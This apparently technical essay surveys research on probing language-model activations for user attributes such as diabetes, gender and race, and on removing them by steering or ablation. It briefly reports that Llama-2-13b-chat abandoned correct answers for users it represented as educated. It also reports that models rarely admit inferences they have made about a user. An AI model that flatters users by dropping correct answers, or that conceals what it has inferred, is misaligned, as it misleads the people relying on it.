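People who tell a chatbot about their diabetes often go on to ask about food, insulin or blood tests. A probe could separate their conversations from everyone else's by detecting these topics, without detecting whether the user has diabetes.

Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, looked for directions for three properties of search queries from the website of a Czech cancer centre: medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. For the two kinds of urgency, they mostly paired an urgent query with a harmless one on the same topic and averaged the differences, so that the topic largely cancelled out. They also kept each topic in only one of the training, development and test sets. They had no such pairs for sensitivity, and compared most of the sensitive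 queries with the average of all administrative ones.

The resulting sensitivity direction mainly separated clinical questions from administrative ones. A query's topic accounted for 81% of the variation in its sensitivity score, compared with 12% for medical urgency and 22% for psychological urgency. Some of that 81% is legitimate, because sensitivity depends partly on topic by definition. But the direction did poorly at distinguishing very sensitive medical questions from ordinary ones.

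A probe can also attach an attribute to the wrong person. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes probes for age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. When a user mentioned a brother or sister, the gender probe's prediction for the user shifted towards the sibling's gender. The mood probe only partly distinguished the user's emotions from the emotional tone of the conversation. If a diabetes probe behaved the same way, it would classify a parent asking about a child's insulin as diabetic. An edit based on that probe could then suppress the child's diagnosis, which the specification says to keep.

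Tests for these mistakes need conversations that separate the diagnosis from the things that usually come with it. For type 1 diabetes, they could include the following:

| The user writes | Does the user have type 1 diabetes? | A wrong reading suggests that the probe responds to |
|---|---|---|
| "My daughter has type 1 diabetes. What should I cook?" | Not stated | anyone's diabetes |
| "How does insulin lower blood glucose?" | Not stated | the medical topic |
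| "I have asthma. What should I cook?" | Not stated | any disclosed illness |
| "I have type 1 diabetes. How do I sort a spreadsheet?" | Yes | food or medical vocabulary |
| "My insulin pump woke me at four. What should I cook?" | Probably | the word "diabetes" alone |

It is also useful to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only word counts. If the classifier does as well on these sentences, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what the model itself has inferred.

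A probe that works on new examples similar to its training texts can still fail on ordinary conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 13 user attributes, including gender, income and emotional state, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote explicit cues for each attribute and placed them in front of 100 ordinary requests. Probes trained on these texts scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar texts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same probes scored 0.39 to 0.43 on a mixture of real chatbot conversations and adversarial prompts.

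Part of that fall may come from a change in the labels. Nobody knew the real users' attributes, so Holmov and colleagues treated the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about each user as the correct labels. Probes trained on the mixture scored about 0.7 on it and between 0.58 and 0.72 on the explicit cues, so their scores fell much less when the kind of text changed. The easiest way to build a diabetes probe is to insert "I have type 1 diabetes" into a few hundred requests, but this result is a reason to distrust such a probe until someone has tested it on conversations where the condition comes up naturally.

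### TalkTuner

Chen and colleagues gave users access to probes in a chatbot called TalkTuner. A dashboard beside the conversation showed the model's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence score for each, and updated after every turn. Users could press a button to strengthen one of these attributes and have the chatbot answer again. When a user selected "male", for instance, the chatbot recommended more masculine clothing.

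Training the probes required conversations with labelled users, which are scarce, so the researchers had ChatGPT and Llama play users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes. The gender probe reached 94% accuracy on a set with equal numbers of each gender, according to *What gives you away*. The researchers originally included non-binary users but dropped the category because the generated conversations and the resulting probes confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Neplenbroek and colleagues object more broadly that a model playing a user often conveys the attribute through stereotypes. A probe trained on such conversations may learn the stereotype along with the attribute. Synthetic patients would probably have the same problem, since a model asked to play someone with diabetes is likely to mention insulin far more often than a real person would.

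Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner on 19 people. After six turns of conversation, the probes were right about the participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Eight participants said they were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that the model was so accurate. Seven said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and eleven enjoyed it and wanted to use it in future. The dashboard also exposed behaviour that lowered people's trust, such as shorter and less detailed answers for women. One participant pointed out that having to mark oneself as having low socioeconomic status could be uncomfortable, and a switch labelled with a diagnosis might bother some users in the same way. These results give only a first impression of how people react, because 19 participants are too few to support an estimate for users in general.

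To change the answers, the researchers added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations:

h′ = h + N × w

A larger N had a larger effect. As Chen and colleagues increased N for high socioeconomic status, the chatbot suggested more expensive apartments and cars. The probes that read an attribute most accurately were not the most effective at changing the answers, so the researchers trained a separate set to control the answers.

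### Why the best reading direction can be the wrong one to edit

A small change to the graph-paper example shows how this can happen. Mentioning diabetes still moves the average point by (3, 4), but suppose the coordinates also vary between conversations for other reasons, the first with a variance of 9 and the second with a variance of 1. A good classifier should rely mostly on the second coordinate, because the first is noisier. The best direction for reading is about (0.08, 1.00). The two groups of conversations are 4.1 standard deviations apart along that direction, but only 2.5 apart along (0.6, 0.8), the direction in which the mention moves the point.

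Using the better classifier's direction for the edit gives a worse result. Subtracting 4 units along (0.08, 1.00) from the point (8, 4) gives about (7.7, 0), but without the mention of diabetes the point would have been (5, 0). The edit removes the change in the second coordinate but leaves most of the change in the first, so a later layer that uses the first coordinate can still respond to the mention.

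Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the full range of directions between these two extremes. They used the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

in which Δμ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, Σ describes how activations vary and correlate within each group, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. (The symbol ∝ means that only the direction of w matters, not its length.) A large λ gives the plain difference between the averages. A smaller λ takes more account of the variation within groups, as the best classifier does in the example. At each setting, Sadeghi and Becker measured how well the direction detected a concept and how strongly it steered the model. They held the side effects on unrelated text constant, so that no direction could win merely by disturbing the model more.

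In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference between averages than those that worked best for reading the concept. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, and the researchers were pushing the model towards them, whereas a user with diabetes wants to remove a concept. The geometry is the same for any attribute, though, so it is worth trying the difference between averages as well as the probe's weights.

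Holmov and colleagues found a similar gap between reading and steering for attributes of the user. They trained a pair of small matrices to compress a conversation's activation into 128 numbers and write it back into a second copy of the model. That copy had to give the same answers about the user without seeing the conversation. The compressed version was slightly worse than the original activation for reading attributes but much better for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction taken from the original activations changed only 21% of the model's multiple-choice answers about the user to the chosen value, compared with 13% for a random direction. The compressed version changed 78%, but it also changed 37% of the answers about attributes it was supposed to leave alone, so it was far from selective.

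Using the difference between averages does not guarantee success either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes trying to steer a model towards correct answers with seven kinds of direction, including a probe's weights and the difference between averages. All seven changed the output, but none in the intended way. The tests were small, and whether an answer is correct is a different sort of property from whether a user has an illness. Still, anyone editing activations should expect to try several directions and judge each by its effect on the chatbot's answers.

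### From readable to used

Suppose a user writes "I have type 1 diabetes" and then asks how to sort a spreadsheet. A probe could well detect the diabetes from the activations at the end of the question, because attention copies information forward whether or not the answer needs it. The sorting instructions might be the same without the disclosure. The attribute would then be readable but have no influence on the answer, so removing it could only make the answer worse.

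*Activation patching* tests whether an activation carries an effect. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes the general method, which is also known as causal mediation analysis. For diabetes, a researcher would write two conversations that differ in one sentence, such as "I have type 1 diabetes" and a neutral sentence with the same number of tokens. The model processes both, and the software saves the activations. It then runs the diabetes conversation again, but at one token in one layer it replaces the activation with the one saved from the neutral conversation. Everything after that point runs as usual. The share of the effect that depends on this location is

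share = (P_with − P_patched) / (P_with − P_without)

where P is the probability of some outcome, such as a low-carbohydrate recipe. If the probability is 45% with the disclosure, 5% without it and 13% after patching, the location accounts for (45 − 13) / (45 − 5), or 80% of the effect. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where an edit could work.

Patching replaces the whole activation, so it also transfers any differences between the two sentences besides the attribute. The shares in the map need not add up to 100%, because the model may hold the same information in several places. Patching only one of those places may then have little effect, even though the model depends on the information.

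*What gives you away* used patching to trace cues about the user through Llama 3.2 3B. It started with 520 pairs of messages that differed in a single feature, such as an emoji, a spelling mistake or a statement about the user. For the ten pairs in each category that changed the probes' readings most, it patched activations from one message into the other, layer by layer. In the early layers, the difference was at the words that had changed. The difference then spread and reached the last token. This shift happened at around layer 16 for emojis and for direct statements about the user. The experiment measured the probe's reading, so it shows how the information reaches the position where the probe is applied, but not whether the model's answer depends on the same route.

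In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) followed up the TalkTuner work by measuring, in several open-weight models, how a user's attributes change the probe's reading and how editing the activations along the probe's direction changes the answer. To check that probes trained on synthetic data also work on real text, they applied their gender probes to comments by Reddit users who had stated their gender. The probes were right 89.5% of the time without further training. This is much better than the scores of Holmov and colleagues' explicit-cue probes on natural text, but those scores average over 13 attributes with up to six possible values each, while this test covered one attribute with two values.

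The researchers then edited the activations while the models answered 120 requests. According to *What Kind of User Are You?*, these edits had the same effects on the answers as stating the attribute in the conversation. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, another LessWrong post, reports how Llama-2-13b-chat responded when a user disputed its correct answer to an arithmetic problem. The model almost always abandoned the answer if its activations represented the user as educated, and usually kept it if they represented the user as uneducated.

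These results establish that the directions can influence the answers, but not that removing them would suppress the attribute's influence. A model might respond to an artificial push along a direction and still normally get its information about the user in some other way. Suppression can be tested by taking a conversation that contains the attribute, removing the direction, and checking whether the answer returns to normal. In an informal trial of this kind in *What Gives You Away*, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a long flight. Adding an emoji shifted the gender reading from male to female and the advice towards anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the activations back towards male, the extra reassurance disappeared. The author warns against generalising from a single example, and the edit replaced one gender with another instead of removing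 gender.

### Steering towards "no information"

Neplenbroek and colleagues tried the kind of removal that a user with diabetes would want. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. Some conversations used neutral items such as bread, and others used items stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

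When the user stated no identity, the stereotyped items changed the probes' readings. In Gemma, the race probe read "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. In Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The researchers had trained the probes only on users' introductions, so the readings may be unreliable after six rounds of talk about food and hobbies, but two other measurements support them. The words the models rated most likely to describe the user shifted towards the stereotyped group, and so did some of the answers. When asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

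When users asked directly about these inferences, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. At least with these models, then, a user could not find out by asking whether the chatbot had inferred an illness.

When the user's stated gender conflicted with the stereotypes in the rest of the conversation, Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Steering towards the stated identity corrected this in all three models, making the user's own group the most likely description in more than 77% of cases by the end of the conversation. At high steering strengths, though, the answers broke down until they contained only the group's name.

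For users who had stated no identity, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered towards the probe's "no information" class instead. This sometimes made the model less likely to describe the user as a member of the stereotyped group, but its answers to indirect questions, such as requests for stories or recommendations, generally mentioned that group even more often than before. A plausible reason is that the "no information" training examples were plain greetings, and the difference in activations between a plain greeting and "I am Asian" may have little in common with what a conversation about miso soup adds.

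This failure matters more for health than the success with stated identities, because when a user wants a diagnosis ignored, there is no alternative identity to steer the model towards. "Does not have diabetes" comes closest, but a model that represents the user as definitely free of diabetes may answer differently from one that has no information about whether the user has it.

### Evidence on health conditions

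None of the studies cited here trains a probe to detect whether a user has a particular illness and then removes the illness's effect on the chatbot's answers, though such work may exist. The closest studies each lack some part of this.

*Who's Asking?* (2025) tested how cues about nine categories of disability in a prompt affect what eight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters infer about the user. The cues led the models to make biased guesses about other demographic attributes. The audit examined the models' responses, so it does not locate a direction for disability in their activations. But if a model infers from a disability that the user has little education, some of the disability's influence on the answer may run through the direction for education, and editing the disability direction in a late layer would not remove that part.

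*Navigating through the hidden embedding space* (2025) deals more closely with depression, deriving steering directions for symptoms such as sadness to improve a model's assessment of mental health. Each direction comes from the difference between cases the model classified correctly and cases it got wrong. Such a direction helps the model judge whether a text expresses sadness, and need not represent "this user is depressed". The edit also has the opposite purpose to suppression, because it makes the model attend more effectively to signs of illness.

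The best evidence that a clinical property can form a direction comes from Řeháček and colleagues' study of cancer queries. On real queries, their medical urgency probe scored 0.65 for agreement with oncologists' grades, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two oncologists scored 0.78 for agreement with each other. For psychological urgency, the figures were 0.81 and 0.96. The probe scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of several setups on the same queries they used for the final test. Urgency is also a property of the message rather than the person, since someone with cancer can ask a routine question, such as where to park, and someone without it can report an emergency.

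A diagnosis would be harder to probe for than gender because there are thousands of conditions, and a direction for diabetes does not show whether a user has epilepsy. Each condition could have its own probe, but each probe would need its own data and tests. A general direction for "this user is ill" would take less work, but removing it would also suppress a user's asthma when the user only wanted to hide diabetes.

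The signs of different conditions also overlap. Doctors prescribe metformin for both type 2 diabetes and polycystic ovary syndrome, and semaglutide for both diabetes and weight loss. Fatigue is consistent with hundreds of diagnoses. Type 2 diabetes is more common in older people, so a probe trained on ordinary conversations might partly detect age instead of diabetes. Using equal numbers of users from each age group in the training data would prevent this, but every other correlated attribute needs to be balanced too.

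Most conditions are also rare, which makes even an accurate probe unreliable. Suppose 1 user in 200 has type 1 diabetes, and a probe correctly identifies 95% of those who have it and 95% of those who don't. Among 10,000 users, it would find about 48 of the 50 people with diabetes and wrongly flag about 498 others. Only about one in eleven of the people it flagged would have the condition. If half the users were women, a gender probe with the same error rates would be correct for 95% of the people it labelled female.

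A condition's rarity matters less when the user has named it and asked the chatbot to ignore it. The software then needs only a direction that captures the effect of the disclosure, and doesn't have to detect who has diabetes. A researcher can get training data for that direction by adding or removing one sentence in many ordinary conversations. The pairs should include cooking, job applications and spreadsheets, so that no single topic defines the direction, and the neutral versions should include mentions of other people's diabetes. Finding the direction is harder when the model has inferred the condition from a pump alarm or a prescription. The researcher then needs natural conversations from people whose diagnosis is known, and few people would agree to publish theirs.

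## Removing a direction while the model generates

Once a researcher has a direction for "this user has type 1 diabetes", software can subtract it from the activations each time the model processes a token. The result depends on how much the software subtracts and in which layers. Researchers have tried this for race, gender and age in film recommendations and hiring decisions. Some edits removed one attribute and left another in place, while others removed both or disrupted the answers. None of the experiments below removed information about a user's illness.

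### One subtraction per token

The researcher starts with matched conversations that differ only in whether they contain the attribute, and then takes four steps.

1. For each pair, subtract the activation without the attribute from the activation with it, usually at the last token of the question. Average these differences over all pairs, so that the quirks of individual conversations largely cancel.
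2. Divide the average by its length. The result is a direction v of length 1.
3. Choose the layers to edit.
4. While the model runs, replace the activation h in those layers with h′ = (I − αvvᵀ)h at each token.

The formula computes the score of h along v, multiplies v by that score to get the part of h that lies along v, and subtracts α times that part from h, where α is the strength of the edit.

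Take h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). The score is 3, and the part of h along v is (3, 0).

- With α = 1, h′ = (0, 4).
- With α = 2, h′ = (−3, 4).
- With α = 5, h′ = (−12, 4).

The edit multiplies the score by 1 − α, so only α = 1 deletes it. A strength of α = 2 reverses the score's sign without changing its size, and larger strengths also increase its size. In the earlier graph-paper example, the score was 8 with diabetes and 3 without. Setting α = 1 changes both scores to 0, but α = 5 changes them to −32 and −12, which are four times as far apart as before. A strong edit may still suppress the attribute's effect if later layers respond only to high positive scores, but the representation still contains the information.

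Yan and colleagues used activation patching to choose which layers to edit, copying activations from conversations with hints about the user into matching neutral conversations. For each attribute, they then edited only the two to six layers that accounted for most of the effect, to limit unintended damage.

The size of the difference between two conversations' activations at a layer is a poor guide to whether to edit there. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave the open-weight model Gemma-3-12B pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. The difference in activations kept growing until the second-to-last layer, but steering changed decisions only when applied in the middle layers. Steering White applicants' activations towards the Black average changed decisions, while steering the other way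 did little. In Qwen2.5 this pattern was reversed. The effect of adding diabetes to a conversation may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect of removing it.

### A neutral value instead of zero

A score of zero does not necessarily mean that the attribute is absent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and there is no reason it should be a model's neutral state. In the graph paper example, ablation left both conversations at a point where neither would normally be. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the term "spoofing" for the danger that later layers will treat the replacement value as real information and respond to it.

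An *affine edit* moves the score to a chosen value b instead:

h′ = h − (v·h − b)v

With h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and b = 1, the result is (1, 4). On the graph paper, the score without diabetes is 3. Setting b to 3 moves the conversation that mentions diabetes from (8, 4) to (5, 0), where it would have been without the mention, and leaves the conversation that never mentioned diabetes in place. Like ablation with α = 1, the affine edit gives every conversation the same score, but this score occurs often when the model runs normally. *Representation Surgery* (2024) derives affine edits that achieve their aim with the smallest possible change to the activations.

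In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that setting the race and gender scores to zero worked in two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. An affine edit, with b set to the midpoint between the two groups' average scores, worked in all of these models.

The midpoint is a suitable target for two groups when neither should be the default, but it is less suitable for diabetes. In the graph-paper example the midpoint is 5.5, so the edit would move both conversations to (6.5, 2), as if each user had half disclosed the condition. A better target is the average score of conversations that never mention diabetes. Those conversations should resemble the one the software is editing. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to steer towards "no information" and failed, probably because their neutral examples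 were plain greetings.

### Film recommendations without the hints

Yan and colleagues' study of film recommendations is the closest published test of what a chatbot user would want. It tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. For each of nine groups, such as Black users or children, GPT-4o wrote 50 conversations containing hints that the user belonged to the group and 50 matching neutral conversations.

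The researchers first tested whether larger changes in the activations went with larger changes in the recommendations. They measured the recommendations by the difference in meaning between the films' plot summaries and by the share of the five films that GPT-4o associated with the group, such as *Black Panther* for Black users. A human annotator agreed with 93% of GPT-4o's labels for race and 83% for gender, but only 63% for age.

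The correlation between activations and plot summaries reached 0.87 for Llama when the conversation hinted that the user was Asian. For hints that the user was Black, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models. Hints that the user was White did not change the recommendations, and the correlation for them was at most 0.34. The activation difference therefore tracks the change in recommendations when there is one. But a conversation that mentions Kwanzaa differs from a neutral one in topic as well as in what it suggests about the user, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two.

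They then ablated directions in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. Each conversation hinted at two attributes, such as race and age, and the edit targeted one. With α = 5, removing the race direction in Qwen3-8B lowered the share of race-associated films by 12.8 percentage points in conversations that also hinted at age, and by 9.2 points in those that also hinted at gender. Each drop is about half a film in a list of five. Removing a random direction changed the share by 0.1 point.

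With exact deletion (α = 1), the same two reductions were only 5.9 and 1.9 points, so more than half of each reduction reported above came from reversing the race score. One possible reason is that the average direction misses much of what each conversation contributes. The researchers tried to reconstruct the activation difference for a conversation with two kinds of hints from versions with one kind each. Versions of the same conversation gave a fit of 0.65, where 1 is perfect, while versions of another conversation gave only 0.10. Another possible reason is that the edit changed only a few layers, so attention in the others could bring the hints back from earlier tokens.

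The stronger edit also changed more of the answer. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points with α = 1 and 2.8 points with α = 5. The film lists changed far more, with an overlap with the unedited lists of 76–89% at α = 1 and 39–59% at α = 5. Some of that change was intended, but replacing an average of half a race-associated film per list does not require changing so much of the list. A small drop in MMLU accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an edit has left the rest of an answer unchanged.

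Other work also finds that the strength of an edit is hard to set. *Why Steering Works* (2026) argues that large edits do damage because they push activations outside the region the model learned to use in training. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people currently choose the strength by trial and error. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a small Llama model steered along a direction for gender-associated language produced coherent text only within a narrow range of strengths. Anyone editing a model this way would therefore have to tune the strength for each model and direction, and probably for each condition.

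### When a second attribute goes too

Yan and colleagues tested selectivity in 18 settings, one for each combination of the three models, three pairs of attributes and two possible targets per pair. The share of films associated with the target fell significantly in seven settings, and in three of those the share associated with the other attribute did not change. These counts are somewhat generous because the researchers reported each setting at the strength that reduced the target's share most. With α = 1, the target's share fell significantly in only three of the 18 settings.

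The table shows changes in percentage points for five of the settings. The last column shows the change in the target when the researchers instead told the model to ignore the attribute.

| Model and hints | Direction removed | Films associated with the target | Films associated with the other attribute | Target after an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, race and gender | Gender | −16.9 | +0.4 | +2.2 |
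| Llama, race and gender | Race | −3.0 | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| Llama, race and gender | Gender | +1.4 | −0.2 | −7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, race and age | Race | −13.0 | −10.4 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, gender and age | Gender | −3.0 | −12.8 | +0.7 |

The edit was most selective in Mistral, where removing gender took out almost one gender-associated film per list and left the race-associated films alone. But this required α = 5, and exact deletion lowered the gender share by only 0.9 points. In Qwen3-8B, removing race took out nearly as many age-associated films as race-associated ones, and removing gender affected age four times as much as gender. A similar edit to remove the influence of a user's type 2 diabetes might also remove adjustments for age that the user wanted to keep.

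This happened even though the researchers had first subtracted from each direction the part that lay along the other attribute's direction. Two directions can be at right angles in the edited layer and still affect each other's results, because later layers compute new values from the edited ones. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects on a larger scale. They steered three open-weight models towards behaviours such as thoroughness or taking the initiative, and scored the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects.

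In one model, steering towards thoroughness also made the answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. One broad pattern, whether answers were longer and more elaborate or terser, accounted for about 64% of the variation. Ong and colleagues added directions for behaviours instead of removing a user's attributes, so their percentages may not apply to diabetes. This pattern is still worth checking for, because an edit that shortened a marathon schedule could drop the advice on blood glucose even if the edit had nothing to do with diabetes.

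Whether ablation works better than an instruction depends on the measure. By the difference in plot summaries, ablation matched or beat the instruction in 16 of the 18 settings, by a factor of up to 9.2 in Qwen3-8B. In Mistral, the instruction moved some recommendations further towards the stereotype. However, Yan and colleagues explain that any edit that changes the list moves its plot summaries away from the reference, whatever the edit removed. This measure therefore favours ablation with α = 5, which changes the list a great deal. Results on the labelled films were mixed, with ablation doing much better for race in Qwen3-8B and gender in Mistral, and the instruction doing better for gender and age in Llama.

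Yan and colleagues regard their ablation as a way to diagnose causes and do not consider it ready for deployment, partly because some personalisation is useful. If a child is using the chatbot, removing the age direction could remove age-appropriate recommendations along with the stereotypes. Similarly, an edit could remove a warning about low blood glucose along with patronising advice.

### Disability and the option not to answer

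*Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) has the closest result on health. It tested the same kind of edit on questions about several groups, including disabled people. The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark that describes two people and asks, for example, which of them did something stereotypical. The text gives the answer to some questions, but not to others, for which the correct answer is "unknown". The disability belongs to a person in the question, not to the user, so the experiment provides little evidence about personalisation. However, it does show one way an edit can look better than it is.

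BBQ's bias score for the questions without an answer is a product:

score = (share of questions where the model names a person) × (how far those answers lean towards the stereotype)

An edit that makes the model say "unknown" more often lowers the score even if its remaining answers lean towards the stereotype as much as before. Li and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B with α = 8, and the share of religion questions where the model named a person fell from 84.5% to 48.5%. The score hardly changed, because the remaining answers leaned towards the stereotype about 1.7 times as strongly as before the edit.

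The results for disability were better. The score fell from 0.153 to 0.040, while the share of questions where the model named a person fell only from 97.8% to 89.8%. If only that share had changed, the score would have been about 0.140, so most of the improvement came from less stereotyped answers. On the questions where the text gives the answer, the disability score was already close to zero, at 0.017, and did not change.

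However, in a test on six of the benchmark's categories, the edit switched 20.8% of the answers to "unknown" on questions where the text gave the answer. A chatbot with a diabetes edit could fail similarly by giving a runner vague advice instead of a clear pace. That advice would count as a success if the edit were judged only by the number of references to diabetes.

Li and colleagues traced the problem partly to the direction used, the averaged difference between stereotyped and unstereotyped answers, which was almost at right angles to the direction that most affected which person the model chose. They built a different direction from *gradients*, which measure how much a small change in the activation would alter the model's score for each possible answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this direction had one-fourteenth the effect of the averaged difference on how often the model answered, and four times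 the effect on its preference between people. An editor could try the same method for diabetes, but would first need to express the unwanted effect as a choice between specific answers, such as declining or accepting an invitation.

### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks' edits for race and gender in job applications are the most successful so far. They gave models real résumés, varying only the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In a simple version of the task, the open-weight models treated the groups almost equally.

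The gaps came back when the researchers made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. The gaps reached 12 points in the study's main results, which average over four instructions against bias, and 15 points with particular instructions. The models consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

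Later audits found gaps in the same direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found either no racial gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black candidates in every model from 2024 or later. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting, and that telling them to disregard gender barely helped.

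Karvonen and Marks took their race and gender directions from a separate set of short, artificial scenarios. They divided each number in the average difference by how much it usually varies, so that a few very large numbers would not dominate, and then normalised the result. They applied the affine edit at every token in every layer. In four open-weight models of 12 to 27 billion parameters, the edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and always to under 2.5 points.

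The edit also worked when the model had to infer a candidate's race from their college. The researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni group, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly White ones. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and an edit built from names largely removed the preference. A college also signals prestige and region, so race may not explain the whole preference. Even so, the result suggests that an edit built from "I have type 1 diabetes" might work when the user mentions only an insulin pump.

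The cost varied between models:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The interview rates are for the realistic task. In the simple task, where there was little bias to remove, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this probably does not fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If two groups are the same size, raising the less favoured group's rate to match the other's raises the average by half the gap. Closing both the race and gender gaps this way would add only 12 points, even if each gap were 12 points, the highest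 of the averaged figures. The edit probably also made the model more lenient towards everyone.

Equal treatment may matter most to an employer comparing candidates. But a user with diabetes wants the answer the chatbot would have given without the diagnosis, and an edit that changes the answers equally with and without the diagnosis does not provide it. Hiring is also an easier test than chat, because the answer is a single yes or no. Karvonen and Marks did not test disability or any health condition.

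### Reusing a direction on another task

A user with diabetes may ask for a cover letter and later a running schedule, so the edit should work on both. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested whether a representation of race learned from one task works on others. They had Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B decide on invented university and job applications in which only the name suggested the applicant's race.

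Nguyen and Tan looked for a *subspace*, a set of directions, instead of a single direction. They trained it so that copying its contents from one applicant's activation to another's would have the same effect as swapping the applicants' names. In Gemma, the best subspace predicted the effect of a swap about 85% of the time, but it took up 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions.

They then compared two edits. *Projection* set everything in the subspace to zero, and *averaging* replaced it with the average over applicants of all races. Their bias score measures how much decisions vary by race for equally qualified applicants, from 0 (no variation) to 50. For university admissions in Gemma, projection lowered the score from 13.5 to 2.6 and averaging lowered it to 5.8. For jobs, averaging lowered it from 8.6 to 5.3, while projection lowered it to 0 because Gemma rejected every applicant. Gemma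 also rejected every applicant when 500 random dimensions were removed, so the rejections probably came from deleting a quarter of the activation, regardless of what that quarter represented.

Nguyen and Tan next applied the subspace from university admissions to three new situations in Gemma, with mixed results:

- On job applications, averaging lowered the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7 and raised the acceptance rate by about 4 points.
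- On university applications set out as a bulleted list, it lowered the bias score but cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%.
- On university applications that stated the applicant's race, it lowered the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8. Averaging the entire activation did about as well, so the race subspace added little.

In LLaMA, neither edit transferred usefully to any of the three. Changing the layout therefore did more harm than changing the task. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reviews similar failures, in which steering stops working after minor rephrasing or pushes some answers in the wrong direction.

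Karvonen and Marks' directions, by contrast, carried over from artificial scenarios to real résumés. Their models were several times larger than Nguyen and Tan's. They also edited one direction per attribute at every token and layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds per attribute at the last token in one layer. No experiment has tested these differences separately, so it is unclear which made the edit transfer.

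Yan and colleagues also compared directions built from hints with directions built from explicit statements of the attribute, and neither was consistently better. In Mistral conversations with hints about race and age, the race direction built from explicit statements changed the recommendations about a seventh as much as the one built from hints. In Qwen3-8B, the age direction built from explicit statements reduced age-associated films by 15.5 points, while the one built from hints did not reduce them at all. A direction built from "I have type 1 diabetes" might therefore work when a memory note contains those words but fail when the model has inferred the condition from a pump alarm. An editor would need to test the direction separately on stated and inferred diabetes, and on prose, lists and memory notes not used to build it.

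## Switching off named features

A researcher needs hundreds of paired conversations to build a direction for type 1 diabetes, and has to write new ones for epilepsy or asthma. A sparse autoencoder could avoid most of that work because it produces thousands of directions at once. The researcher can search their labels for one that mentions diabetes and switch it off. In the closest medical test, this method worked on a simple writing task but had almost no effect on realistic clinical tasks. One company has since tried training a model with labelled concepts from the start instead.

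### From an activation to features and back

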